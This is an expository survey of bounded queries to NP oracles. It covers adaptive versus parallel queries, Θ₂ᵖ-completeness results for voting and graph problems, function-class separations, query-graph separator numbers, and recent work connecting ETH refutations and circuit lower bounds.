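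Ten rounds of 100 queries would give 101^10, or about 110 quintillion, possible lists of numbers. For any fixed number of rounds, the total is polynomial in n, but the exponent grows with the number of rounds. The proof still works for a growing number of rounds if the product of f_j + 1 over all rounds stays below a polynomial, where f_j is the number of queries in round j. That allows about log n rounds of constant size. With no limit on the number of rounds, the solver can ask one query per round and decide everything in P^NP.

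Elections provide a natural problem with two rounds. Suppose that n voters each approve some of the candidates for a committee with k seats. If at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, *strong justified representation* requires that every voter in that group approve at least ℓ members of the committee. Such a committee may not exist. For example, suppose there are six voters, two seats and three candidates. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve the first candidate, voters 3, 4 and 5 approve the second, and voters 5, 6 and 1 approve the third. Every voter must then approve at least one committee member. Voters 2, 4 and 6 each approve only one candidate, and those candidates are all different, so the committee would need three seats.

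To decide whether a suitable committee exists, a solver can first ask, for each voter and each ℓ, whether the voter belongs to a group that is owed ℓ members. It can then use the answers to ask whether some committee gives every voter what they are owed. This last query depends on all the earlier answers, which can form exponentially many patterns. In *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation*, Ai and Tao (2026) proved that the extra query adds no power, which is a special case of Buss and Hay's theorem about rounds, and that the problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. In their proof, the solver compares the number of satisfiable first-round formulas with the largest number of first-round yes answers it can prove while also making the last answer yes. It accepts exactly when the two numbers are equal.

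Limiting memory has the same effect as limiting rounds. Buss and Hay showed that a solver with O(log n) bits of working memory, not counting the space for writing out queries, can decide only problems in Θ₂ᵖ, however many adaptive queries it makes to SAT. Its memory has only polynomially many possible states, and its state when it starts writing a query determines the whole query. It can therefore make only polynomially many different queries, and a fixed list can include them all. To gain more from adaptive queries than from a fixed list, a solver needs enough memory to keep track of earlier answers.

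### Polynomially many adaptive questions

These results do not settle whether O(log n) adaptive queries, which give Θ₂ᵖ, are as powerful as polynomially many, which give P^NP. Buss and Hay constructed an oracle that separates the two classes when all the machines involved may query it.

The oracle holds a set A of binary strings, and the problem is to decide whether the last string of length n in A, in dictionary order, ends in 1. Questions to NP may also refer to A. An adaptive solver can find the last string by binary search, using about n questions of the form "Does A contain a string of length n at or after y?"

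To defeat a solver with a fixed list of m questions, an adversary starts with no strings of length n in A and adds them in dictionary order, alternating between strings that end in 1 and strings that end in 0. Every addition reverses the correct answer, so at least one of the m answers must also change or the solver will be wrong. The adversary can ensure that answers change only from no to yes, because a proof of a yes answer is short and can depend on the absence of only polynomially many strings, which the adversary never adds. The m answers can then change at most m times in total, but the 2^n strings of length n leave room for many more additions. Eventually, an addition reverses the correct answer without changing any of the m answers, and the solver is wrong.

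Like Beigel's proof, this one counts how many times the verdict changes. With a list of m questions to NP, the verdict can change at most m times, but a problem about the last string in a set can require exponentially many changes.

Buss and Hay also found an oracle that makes Θ₂ᵖ equal to P^NP, even though each additional parallel query still adds power relative to that oracle. A proof technique that works relative to every oracle therefore cannot settle whether the two classes are equal. The question was still open in 2026, when Nikabadi, Rotenberg and Wulf wrote in *The Gallai Vertex Problem is Θ₂ᵖ-Complete* that complexity theorists strongly believe the classes differ but that nobody knows.

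### If one question did the work of two

By Beigel's theorem, two adaptive queries to NP are as powerful as three parallel ones. Jim Kadin showed in 1988 that if one query could always replace two, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

*Two Queries* (Buhrman and Fortnow, 1999) explains the idea using pairs of formulas (F, G). Call a pair *mixed* if F is unsatisfiable and G is satisfiable. Recognising mixed pairs takes two queries. If one query were enough, some polynomial-time program could turn each pair into a single formula R and a sign. The pair would be mixed exactly when R is satisfiable if the sign is plus, and exactly when R is unsatisfiable if the sign is minus.

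Such a program would provide short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, and few theorists believe that such proofs exist in general. Suppose that for some G, the program turns (F, G) into a satisfiable R with a plus sign. Then G and a satisfying assignment for R prove that F is unsatisfiable. An unsatisfiable formula is *easy* if it has a proof of this kind, and *hard* otherwise. If all the unsatisfiable formulas of a given length are easy, they all have short proofs.

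If a hard formula H of that length exists, it can help prove that other formulas of that length are unsatisfiable. Since H is unsatisfiable, the pair (H, G) is mixed exactly when G is satisfiable. If the program turns (H, G) into a formula R with a plus sign, R must be unsatisfiable, because otherwise H would be easy. The pair is then not mixed, so G is unsatisfiable. If the sign is minus, a satisfying assignment for R proves that G is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable G of that length has one of these two proofs.

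So a single hint for each length, either a hard formula or the fact that none exists, would be enough to give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof. Chee Yap had already shown that the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level if such hints exist.

Kadin's argument also shows that, for any fixed k, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if k + 1 parallel queries were no more powerful than k. *The Boolean Hierarchy and the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Chang and Kadin, 1993) showed that a constant number of queries to a level-2 oracle would then decide every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This collapse is deeper than the one in Kadin's original paper, and the new proof avoids a step in which Stephen Mahaney had found an error.

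Buhrman and Fortnow showed that if one NP query could replace two, then one query would be enough for all of P^NP, which allows polynomially many adaptive queries. Richard Chang then proved the same for k and k + 1 adaptive queries, for any fixed k. Saving even one query in this way would therefore make Θ₂ᵖ equal to P^NP, and polynomially many adaptive queries to NP would be no more powerful than polynomially many fixed in advance.

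Buhrman and Fortnow gave an oracle for which one query equals two but NP and coNP still differ. With this oracle, the equality therefore does not give the neater conclusion that NP = coNP, meaning that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof without any hints. The oracle solves a very powerful class of problems directly but also hides at most one special string at each of a few widely spaced lengths. A solver first works out the answer without a special string, then uses its single query to ask whether there is one that reverses the answer. One query is therefore enough for everything in P^NP.

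A second query can also help a randomised algorithm. The usual way to make such an algorithm more reliable is to run it many times and take a majority vote, but then the number of queries grows with the number of runs. *Amplification with One NP Oracle Query* (Watson, 2022) shows how to combine queries from different runs. An algorithm that uses one NP query and is right 76 per cent of the time can be made almost always right, still with one query. If it is right only 70 per cent of the time, black-box techniques can bring it arbitrarily close to 75 per cent with one query, but no further. With two parallel queries, it can also be made almost always right.

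### Complete problems

Like NP, Θ₂ᵖ has problems that are complete under many-one reductions, and one comes from mind changes. For any problem in Θ₂ᵖ, we can write the questions "Can the verdict change at least i times?" for i = 1, 2, 3, … as a list of formulas. The satisfiable formulas all come first, and the verdict depends only on whether their number is odd or even. Buss and Hay gave a version with one formula, where the task is to decide whether the number of variables that are each true in at least one satisfying assignment is odd.

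Most proofs that a problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ start from such a list, following Wagner's method. Nikabadi and colleagues applied this method to a question that Tibor Gallai raised in 1966. A path in a graph is a route along its edges that never repeats a node, and a *Gallai vertex* is a node that lies on every longest path. Some connected graphs have a Gallai vertex, but not all do.

A fixed list of questions is enough to decide whether a graph has a Gallai vertex, which is a node whose removal makes the longest path shorter. For every length, the solver asks whether the graph has a path at least that long, and asks the same about each graph formed by removing one node. For a graph with 50 nodes, this takes 2,550 parallel questions, and by Beigel's theorem 12 adaptive ones can replace them.

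To show that the problem is hard, Nikabadi and colleagues turned each formula on Wagner's list into a piece of graph whose longest path is one edge longer if the formula is satisfiable. They joined the pieces for the odd-numbered formulas into one chain and those for the even-numbered formulas into another. The longest paths through the two chains have the same length if the number of satisfiable formulas is even, and the odd chain's is one edge longer if the number is odd. They then attached one copy of the odd chain and two copies of the even chain to a known graph without a Gallai vertex. The resulting graph has a Gallai vertex exactly when the two lengths differ.

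Voting rules supplied some of the earliest natural examples. In 1876 Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, proposed that the winner should be the candidate who needs the fewest swaps between neighbouring candidates on the voters' ranked ballots to beat every rival head-to-head. Whether t swaps are enough for a given candidate is a question in NP, and a solver can ask it for every candidate and every t at once. Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra (formerly Hemachandra) and Jörg Rothe proved that deciding whether a given candidate wins is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. Similar results followed for Young's and Kemeny's voting rules.

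When goods are divided, whether a fixed list of questions is enough can depend on how large the numbers are. In *Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Bu and Tao (2026) studied whether indivisible items can be shared out so that the allocation is envy-free, meaning nobody prefers another person's bundle, and the total value to all recipients is as high as possible. An item's value could depend on what else is in the bundle. If each item can add only 0 or 1 to a bundle's value, the problem is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, even with two people. With two people and 100 items, the total is at most 200, so the solver can ask, for every total up to 200, whether some allocation reaches it and whether some envy-free allocation does. This takes about 400 parallel questions.

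Sylvain Bouveret and Jérôme Lang proved in 2008 that the problem is complete for P^NP if values can be arbitrary whole numbers. When a bundle's value can have 100 binary digits, the same list would need more than 10^30 questions, while binary search finds the highest total with about a hundred adaptive queries. A different list of polynomial length could work only if Θ₂ᵖ equals P^NP.

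## 1988–2014: when the answer sought is a string and not a yes or no

The census argument finds the correct yes-or-no answer about a list of formulas without identifying which ones are satisfiable. But a solver may have to report which formulas are satisfiable, or produce a satisfying assignment. The output is then a string of bits, and nobody knows how to replace a long fixed list of questions with a few adaptive ones. There is good evidence that no such method exists.

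FP^NP_∥, the parallel class, contains the functions that a polynomial-time solver can compute with one round of parallel queries to an NP oracle. FP^NP_log, the logarithmic class, contains those it can compute with O(log n) adaptive queries. By flattening, every function in the logarithmic class is also in the parallel class. If the output is a single bit, the two classes are equal and correspond to Θ₂ᵖ.

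### Counting the possible outputs

On a given input, a solver's output depends only on the answers it receives, so a solver that makes k yes-or-no queries has at most 2^k possible outputs. Three adaptive queries are enough to answer any yes-or-no question about which of seven formulas are satisfiable. But a full report of which ones are satisfiable is a seven-bit string with 128 possible values, and three queries can produce at most eight of them. A parallel solver can produce the full string by querying all seven formulas at once.

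The count alone does not rule out three queries, because the solver can read the formulas and might narrow the 128 strings to eight without the oracle. But a solver that could always do this would be remarkably good at SAT, as a slightly smaller case shows.

Suppose that two adaptive queries were always enough to report which of four formulas are satisfiable. A computer without an oracle could run that solver on all four patterns of answers and collect at most four candidate strings, one of them correct. It could then decide whether any formula F is satisfiable. It replaces F with two formulas, one with the first variable true and one with it false, then splits those on the second variable, and so on. At least one formula on the list is satisfiable exactly when F is. Whenever the list has four or more formulas, the computer takes four of them and looks for 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 among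 the candidates:

- If one is missing, say 0100, then the second formula is not the only satisfiable one, and the computer can safely drop it.
- If all four are there, they are the only candidates. The string 0000 is therefore wrong, some formula on the list is satisfiable, and so is F.

The list never holds more than six formulas, and once no variables remain, each formula is either true or false. The procedure takes polynomial time, so P would equal NP. The argument works for any oracle, so replacing SAT with a stronger one would not help. Chang and Squire record a sharper version in *Bounded Query Functions with Limited Output Bits*. For any fixed k of at least 2, P equals NP if k adaptive queries can compute every function that 2^k − 1 parallel queries can.

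The pruning method can fail when the number of queries is logarithmic. If the formulas have N symbols in total, c log₂ N queries leave N^c candidates, and pruning needs at least as many formulas as candidates. For 1,024 formulas of 1,024 symbols each, N is 2^20. Ten queries (c = ½) leave 1,024 candidates, exactly as many as there are formulas. Twenty queries (c = 1) leave more than a million candidates, which is too many for 1,024 formulas. Using shorter formulas would allow more of them, but never more than N.

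Naik and Selman (1999), in *Adaptive versus nonadaptive queries to NP and p-selective sets*, got around this for any fixed multiple of log n by making a stronger assumption, that the parallel class is *effectively* included in the class with that many adaptive queries. This means roughly that some procedure converts each parallel solver into an adaptive one. They also showed that the logarithmic class would contain the parallel one if some p-selective problem were NP-hard under truth-table reductions. A problem is *p-selective* if a fast program can look at any two inputs and pick one that is a yes instance whenever either of them is. Threshold questions have this property, since the lower threshold is always the safer choice. Any m questions to a p-selective problem can be ordered so that all the yes answers come first, which leaves only m + 1 possible patterns of answers. Under the hardness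 condition, logarithmically many NP queries would be enough to find the right pattern.

Counting outputs is not the whole explanation, however. One example is the function that takes three formulas and returns two bits: whether the highest-numbered satisfiable formula has an odd number, and whether the number of satisfiable formulas is odd. By Beigel's theorem, two adaptive queries can compute either bit alone. Two answers can form four patterns, enough for the four possible outputs. Yet Chang and Squire proved that if two adaptive queries can compute both bits together, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level.

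Their proof uses lists where the satisfiable formulas come first, so that the two bits agree and the correct output is 00 or 11. Unless the solver's four branches then end in 00, 11, 00 and 11, the hierarchy collapses by an older argument. But that pattern leaves no branch for the output 10. The proof then adds an unrelated condition H to the first formula. If H is satisfiable, the list keeps its form and the branches must stay the same. If H is unsatisfiable, so is the first formula, and the correct output is 10 whenever the other two are satisfiable. In that case, either the solver changes its branches, which reveals without an oracle that H is unsatisfiable, or it leaves them unchanged, which reveals that the third formula is unsatisfiable. Chang and Squire combined these two kinds of information with a short hint for each input length to prove the collapse.

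### Finding a satisfying assignment bit by bit

The most familiar task with a string as its output is to find a satisfying assignment. Let F be a formula with variables a, b, c and d that is true when exactly one of a and b is true, exactly one of c and d is true, and at least one of b and c is true. Written in the order abcd, with 1 for true, its satisfying assignments are 1010, 0110 and 0101. An adaptive solver can find one of them by fixing the variables in turn:

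| Is F satisfiable with… | Answer | Assignment so far |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1? | yes | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 1? | no | 10 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1? | yes | 101 |
| a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 1? | no | 1010 |

The solver then checks that 1010 satisfies F. If F were unsatisfiable, every answer would be no, and the candidate 0000 would fail this check. A formula with n variables takes n adaptive queries, while flattening them into a list fixed in advance takes 2^n − 1 queries, or 15 for this formula.

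A shorter fixed list, with one question per variable, does not produce a satisfying assignment for F. Suppose the solver asks in parallel whether F has a satisfying assignment with a = 1, whether it has one with b = 1, and likewise for c and d. The correct answer to all four is yes, but 1111 does not satisfy F because the answers refer to different assignments. In the adaptive version, every question includes the values already fixed, so the answers all refer to the same assignment.

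Because the solver always tries 1 first, it finds the satisfying assignment that comes last in dictionary order. Mark Krentel proved in 1988 that finding this assignment is as hard as any task a polynomial-time solver can do with polynomially many adaptive queries to an NP oracle. The proof turns an adaptive run into one formula. Its leading variables a₁, a₂, …, a_k stand for the oracle's answers, and later variables hold proofs. If a_i is 1, the formula requires the proof variables to contain a satisfying assignment for the i-th query, which is the one the solver would write after receiving the answers a₁ to a_(i−1). If a_i is 0, the formula requires no proof.

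An assignment can therefore wrongly record a no, but never a yes. If the true answer to the first query is yes, some assignment begins with 1, and it comes after every assignment that begins with 0. So the last assignment has the correct first answer and hence the correct second query, and the same reasoning applies to each later answer. Anyone who has this assignment can use its answers to finish the solver's work without an oracle.

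Logarithmically many queries are almost certainly too few to find any satisfying assignment, let alone the last one. If a polynomial-time solver could find one with c log₂ n queries, a computer could run it on all n^c possible patterns of answers and test each output against the formula. This would find a satisfying assignment in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

### Leaving only one solution

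If F had only one satisfying assignment, the four parallel questions would have found it, because all four answers would describe that assignment. Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed in 1986 how to use random choices to leave only one satisfying assignment. The solver picks a random subset of the variables and randomly requires either an even or an odd number of them to be true. For example, requiring an even number of a and d to be true rules out 1010 and 0101 but keeps 0110. With this requirement added to each, the four parallel questions get the answers no, yes, yes, no, which spell out 0110.

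For this formula, one random requirement leaves exactly one solution with probability 3/8. A formula with more solutions needs more requirements. Each satisfying assignment survives k of them with probability p = 2^(−k), and any two both survive with probability p². If there are S satisfying assignments, the probability that exactly one survives is at least

S·p·(1 − (S − 1)·p).

When S·p is between 1/4 and 1/2, this is at least 3/16. The solver does not know S, but some k from 1 to n + 1 puts S·p in that range. It can therefore prepare a random set of requirements for each of these n + 1 values of k and ask the n questions about every set in one round. The answers give it n + 1 candidate assignments, and it checks them all.

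For n = 100, this takes 10,100 parallel questions instead of 100 adaptive ones. Twenty independent repetitions, all in the same round, use 202,000 questions and succeed with probability above 98 per cent. Listing in advance every question that a 100-question adaptive procedure might ask would take 2^100 − 1 questions, about 10^30. Shai Ben-David, Benny Chor, Oded Goldreich and Michael Luby used this method in their work on average-case complexity to turn a procedure that decides whether solutions exist into one that finds them with non-adaptive queries.

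No one knows whether a solver can do this without randomness. Adam Klivans and Dieter van Melkebeek showed that it can if some problem solvable in time 2^(cn) needs exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits may query SAT. Under that assumption, a deterministic solver can write out polynomially many sets of requirements, at least one of which leaves a single solution.

A single round therefore takes about n² questions instead of n, and Akinori Kawachi, Benjamin Rossman and Osamu Watanabe proved in 2014 that, in a black-box setting, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. In their setting, the oracle holds a hidden non-empty set W of n-bit strings. The solver may toss coins but must fix all its yes-or-no questions about W in advance, and it must name a member of W with probability greater than 1/2. The questions must be *monotone*, meaning that adding strings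 to W can never change an answer from yes to no. "Does W contain a string that begins with 1?" is monotone, and so are the questions in Valiant and Vazirani's method. Without some such restriction, n parallel questions would be enough, because the solver could ask for each bit of the first string in W.

The bound comes from the range of sizes W can have. Suppose n = 100 and each string is in W at random with probability 2^(−k). The answer to "Does W contain anything in this region of 2^50 strings?" is almost certainly yes when k is 10 and almost certainly no when k is 90, so the question is informative only when k is about 50. Every monotone question likewise yields useful information for only a few values of k. Since the solver does not know k, it has to spread its questions over about n values. For a typical k, it needs information proportional to n to name a member of W, so the total number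 of questions is proportional to n².

Kawachi, Rossman and Watanabe proved the same bound for questions that an NP machine can answer if it can test whether strings are in W. Like other black-box results, the theorem does not rule out shorter lists for SAT itself, where the solver can also study the formula.

### What equality would imply

Isolation also gives strong evidence that the parallel and logarithmic classes differ. Once the random requirements have left a single solution, a parallel solver can compute its bits. If the two classes were equal, some adaptive solver could compute the same string with c log n queries. A computer could then try all n^c patterns of answers, as before, and check the resulting strings. This would be a fast randomised algorithm that finds satisfying assignments without an oracle.

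Every problem in NP would then have a polynomial-time randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers yes and rarely wrongly answers no (NP = RP). Problems whose yes instances each have exactly one proof would all be in P, so they would not need randomness. Few theorists believe either consequence. Richard Beigel, Seinosuke Toda and Alan Selman established results of this kind between 1988 and 1994.

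Jenner and Torán (1995), in *Computing functions with parallel queries to NP*, looked for consequences that do not involve randomness. They showed that if the two classes were equal, proofs for any problem in NP could be shorter by a polylogarithmic factor (a power of log n), and a deterministic algorithm could solve the problem in time 2^(n^(O(1/log log n))). They also considered a third class, for solvers with only logarithmic working memory and logarithmically many queries. All three classes coincide for yes-or-no outputs, but if the third equalled either of the others for string outputs, every problem in P would be solvable in logarithmic memory.

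In 1995 a subexponential algorithm for SAT looked like an absurd consequence. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formalized that intuition in 1999 as the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), the conjecture that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables per clause, in time 2^(εn) on formulas with n variables. Two algorithms found by AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites an elementary refutation that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published in November.

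OpenAI's deterministic algorithm counts the satisfying assignments of a formula in time 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))). Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, note that the log log n disappears if the number of clauses is at most a constant times n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another deterministic counting algorithm. An internal Claude model discovered it, and it has a formal version in the proof checker Lean. According to Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, its bound in terms of n has the same form, and it has a second bound of 2^(O(m/√(log m))) for 3-SAT with m clauses.

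These running times are far longer than equality would give. If n is 2^64, then log n is 64 and log log n is 6, with logarithms to base 2. Without the hidden constants, the exponent in Jenner and Torán's bound is then 2^(64/6), or about 1,600, while the exponent in the October bound is three quarters of 2^64, or about 14 billion billion. The October algorithms divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than √(log n), whereas equality would reduce it to less than any fixed power of n.

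Shorter proofs are a more modest consequence, but they too would go beyond the October results. For example, if n-bit proofs shrank by a factor of log n, a computer could try them all in about 2^(n/log n) steps, which is fewer than the October bounds for large n.

Nobody can now object, however, that equality would contradict ETH. An older conjecture can take ETH's place in that argument. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose a return to Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt's *Satisfiability Hypothesis* from 1990, which states that no algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0. The October algorithms are consistent with it, because their exponent exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε once n is large enough. Equality would refute both this hypothesis and the weaker one that Brunner and colleagues suggest as a fallback,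 which requires only that the exponent be at least some fixed positive power of L. NP = RP would be a far more drastic result than any of these, since it would give SAT a randomised polynomial-time algorithm.

The October algorithms also offer no practical replacement for the oracle. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's faster algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin lowered the size at which Anthropic's method overtakes the best earlier algorithms from about 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420, still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proved that one class of algorithms built on the same idea, which combine the parts of a formula in two balanced merging steps, cannot run in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant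 c > 0. Getting from the October bounds to Jenner and Torán's would therefore take a different method, or at least a way of merging outside this class.

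## 1993–2026: questions that depend on each other as a chain, a tree or a graph

A question may depend on only one or two earlier answers. Counts of queries and rounds don't show this, so complexity theorists also draw a *query graph*. Each query is a node, and an arrow runs from query u to query v if the wording of v depends directly on the answer to u. The arrows never form a loop, because the solver must have an answer before it can use it. The answer to one final query is the solver's verdict.

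In the bit-by-bit search for a satisfying assignment, an arrow runs from every query to every later one. Any adaptive solver can be drawn this way if each node represents the question of whether the solver's next formula, given the earlier answers, is satisfiable. Unrestricted query graphs therefore capture all of P^NP, as Gottlob (1995) showed in *NP Trees and Carnap's Modal Logic*.

Gottlob's main theorem, first announced in 1993, applies when queries to NP form a tree, meaning that each answer feeds into exactly one later query. O(log n) adaptive queries can replace a tree of n queries, and flattening turns these into one parallel round of polynomially many queries.

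Such trees arise in the modal logic of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, where "necessarily F" is true exactly when F is true under every assignment to its variables. In the formula "necessarily (p or not necessarily p)", the inner "necessarily p" is false because p can be false, so "not necessarily p" is true. The outer question is then whether "p or true" always holds, and it does. Each "necessarily" is directly inside at most one other, so the questions form a tree. Gottlob proved that checking validity in this logic is complete for Θ₂ᵖ.

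### Weighting the answers

The proof gives each query a weight and turns the whole computation into a search for the highest score. A candidate solution lists a claimed answer to every query. The wording of a query can depend on the answers to earlier ones, so each yes needs a proof for the version of the query that the earlier claimed answers produce. A no needs no proof. The score is the total weight of the queries with a claimed answer of yes.

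Suppose there are five queries, A to E. The answers to A and B determine the wording of C, and the answers to C and D determine the wording of E, which gives the verdict. The true answers are yes for A and D and no for B, C and E. If A had been answered no, C and E would have been worded differently, and the answer to both would have been yes.

| Query | Feeds into | Weight | True sheet | Sheet that hides A's yes |
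|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | 4 | yes | no |
| B | C | 4 | no | no |
| C | E | 2 | no | yes |
| D | E | 2 | yes | yes |
| E | verdict | 1 | no | yes |
| Score | | | 6 | 5 |

If every query had weight 1, the false sheet would win by three to two. The weights prevent this because each query weighs one more than all queries downstream of it combined.

The first wrong answer on any false sheet must be a no that should be a yes, because its question has the right wording and a false yes would have no proof. Changing it to yes adds its weight to the score. Some proofs downstream may then fail, but changing every downstream answer to no loses at least one point less than the correction gained. Every false sheet therefore scores less than some other sheet, so only the true answers can reach the highest score.

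"Does some sheet score at least 7?" is a question in NP, because the sheet and its proofs are short and checkable. The weights add up to 13, so there are 14 possible scores, and a binary search of four queries finds the highest score that any sheet achieves. That score is 6. Only E has an odd weight, so an even score means the verdict is no. The solver has used four queries instead of five.

In a single round, every query has weight 1, so the highest score is the number of yes answers, as in the census argument. For two rounds of 100 queries, weights of 101 in the first round and 1 in the second give the same ranking of pairs that Buss and Hay used.

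### Long chains and questions with many inputs

Binary search takes about as many queries as the total weight has binary digits. This is a problem even for trees, because a tree can be a chain, and on a chain the weights double with each step back from the end. A chain of 100 queries has a total weight of 2^100 − 1, so the search takes 100 queries, as many as the chain itself.

The solver can flatten a chain more directly. If each query depends only on the answer just before it, every query after the first has two possible wordings, and the solver can ask both. A chain of 100 queries then becomes 199 parallel questions. The same method works for any graph in which no query directly uses more than three earlier answers. Each query then has at most eight wordings, so 8n questions are enough for n queries.

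The difficult cases involve questions that combine many answers. Suppose a procedure has 100 stages. Each stage has 100 independent side questions and a main question that depends on their answers and on the previous main answer. These 10,100 queries form a tree. Each main question after the first has 2^101 possible wordings, far too many to list. Using weights alone leads to a search of 108 queries.

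Combining the two methods works much better, replacing 10,100 queries with 16. The solver makes two copies of every main question after the first, one for each possible answer to the previous main question. No other question depends on a copy, so each copy gets weight 1. The side questions get weight 3, or 2 in the first stage. The weights total 30,099, so the solver can find the highest score with 15 queries. It uses one more query to ask whether following the main answers from stage to stage on a sheet with that score leads to a final yes.

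Even a tree with no single main line contains a query whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than half of the remaining queries. The solver removes that query, makes two copies of each piece, one for each possible answer to the removed query, and repeats this inside the pieces. For 1,023 queries, this takes ten levels of removals. Each query ends up with at most 512 copies, and each copy has at most nine queries downstream, so its weight is at most 512. The total weight is below 2^28, so the solver can find the highest score with 28 queries and get the verdict with one more, whatever the shape of the tree.

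The solver needs many more copies when many questions reuse the same answers. If every query depends directly on all earlier ones, query i has 2^(i−1) possible wordings, and removing any single query leaves the rest of the graph connected. The weights are the same as on a chain, but a few copies are no longer enough to shrink them.

### Separator number

Gharibian and Rudolph (2021), in *On polynomially many queries to NP or QMA oracles*, measured how far a graph is from being a tree by its *separator number*. This is the smallest s such that, in every part of the graph, one can remove at most s queries and leave connected pieces that each contain at most half of the remaining queries, rounded up. The direction of the arrows does not matter.

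A tree has separator number 1. Two long chains that start at the same query and meet again at another form a ring. A ring has separator number 2, because removing one query leaves a single connected chain, but removing two opposite queries leaves two separate halves. If all n queries are directly linked to one another, removing queries never disconnects the graph, and the separator number is n − 1.

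Gharibian and Rudolph proved that a solver running in time 2^(O(s log n)) needs only O(s log n) adaptive queries for a graph with n queries. Their solver removes up to s queries at a time, rather than one, and copies the remaining pieces of the graph for each of the 2^s possible patterns of answers. For any fixed s, the problem is therefore in Θ₂ᵖ. If s is about log n, O(log² n) queries are enough, but the solver's running time grows faster than any polynomial, and the length of its questions can too. If s is proportional to n, the theorem doesn't reduce the number of queries.

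They consider it unlikely that O(s) queries are enough in general. If O(s) were enough, a constant number of adaptive queries could replace any polynomial number of parallel ones, because parallel queries that feed into one verdict form a star, which has separator number 1.

Flattening can require relatively few questions even when the separator number is large. For example, 121 queries can be arranged in an 11-by-11 grid where each depends on the answers directly above it and to its left. The separator number is about 11, since splitting the grid in half means removing roughly a whole column. But no query has more than four wordings, and a list of 441 questions covers them all. For queries to NP, then, flattening requires relatively few questions if the dependence is close to a tree or if each query uses few earlier answers. Known methods require many more when queries combine many answers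 that other queries also reuse.

The theorem also holds for QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, where some questions have no correct answer. Gharibian and Rudolph changed the scoring so that a yes claim scores its weight times the probability that the checker accepts its proof, and a no claim scores half its weight. A true yes can score at least two thirds of its weight and a false yes at most one third, so correcting a wrong answer always gains at least a sixth of the weight. A query must therefore weigh more than six times as much as the queries that use its answer directly. If a question has no correct answer, either claim may score higher, and the solver can accept either one. Because two copies of such a question might receive different answers, the solver first merges copies that have the same inputs.

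### The levels between Θ₂ᵖ and P^NP

The classes for O(log² n) queries, O(log³ n) queries and so on lie between Θ₂ᵖ, which allows O(log n) queries, and P^NP (also written Δ₂ᵖ), which allows polynomially many. Castro and Seara (1991), in *Characterizations of some complexity classes between Θ₂ᵖ and Δ₂ᵖ*, proved that O(log^k n) adaptive queries have the same power as O(log^(k−1) n) rounds of parallel queries, for every fixed k ≥ 1. Circuits of polynomial size and depth O(log^(k−1) n) also have the same power if each gate may answer an NP question about its inputs.

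For an input of 2^20 bits, log² n is 400. A solver with 400 adaptive queries can divide them into 20 groups of 20 and replace each group with one round of 2^20 − 1 questions asked together. Conversely, in 20 rounds of that size, the number of yes answers in each round can take 2^20 values, so there are 2^400 possible lists of counts. Binary search over these lists, ranked by Buss and Hay's method, finds the true one with 400 queries, and one more query gives the final answer.

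This also gives a bound for graphs of any shape. If the longest path of arrows contains d queries, the solver can ask all the queries in d rounds, so O(d log n) adaptive queries are enough.

Nobody has proved that any two of these levels differ, but Castro and Seara constructed an oracle that separates them all. To separate level k from level k + 1, they hide a set of strings of length log^(k+1) n and ask whether the first string in the set is an even number. Binary search finds that string with log^(k+1) n queries. An adversary argument like Buss and Hay's shows that a solver limited to O(log^k n) queries fails, because the adversary can reverse the correct answer more often than the solver's list of yes counts can rise.

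Less is known about larger numbers of queries when the output is a string. In *Bounded Queries and the NP Machine Hypothesis*, Chang and Purini noted that n queries to SAT might compute everything that n² queries can, and that this has no known consequence that would make it implausible. Assuming a variant of Pavan and Selman's Hypothesis H, they ruled out the most extreme case, in which n queries can compute everything that any polynomial number can. In this variant, a puzzle may have several solutions, but for some ε > 0 no program running in time 2^(n^ε) can solve infinitely many of the puzzles. It follows that for every d there is a larger k such that n^k queries to SAT can compute something that n^d queries to any oracle cannot. Otherwise a program could solve the puzzles faster than the hypothesis allows by trying all 2^(n^d) patterns of answers.

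More of these levels can collapse with a different oracle. A PP oracle determines whether more than half of all candidate proofs are valid. Beigel and Fu proved that one question to it can replace a logarithmic-depth circuit of PP gates, where a gate with k inputs adds log k to the depth.

### Counting rounds to prove circuit lower bounds

In July 2026, the number of rounds became important in a proof about circuit size. Claude Shannon showed by counting that most functions on n bits need circuits with about 2^n/n gates, but it is hard to identify a particular one. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, found one that a solver can compute in exponential time, given one extra bit of information for each input length and an oracle for a version of NP with randomised proof checking.

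Ren and Williams's proof uses an older procedure that turns one hard function into others. The procedure may take exponential time, but it needs relatively few rounds of NP queries. They consider a complete record of a run, including a proof for every yes answer. If the number of yes answers is correct in every round and all the proofs are valid, the record must contain the correct output. For 100 rounds of 2^20 − 1 queries, these counts take up 2,000 bits, while the answers take more than 100 million.

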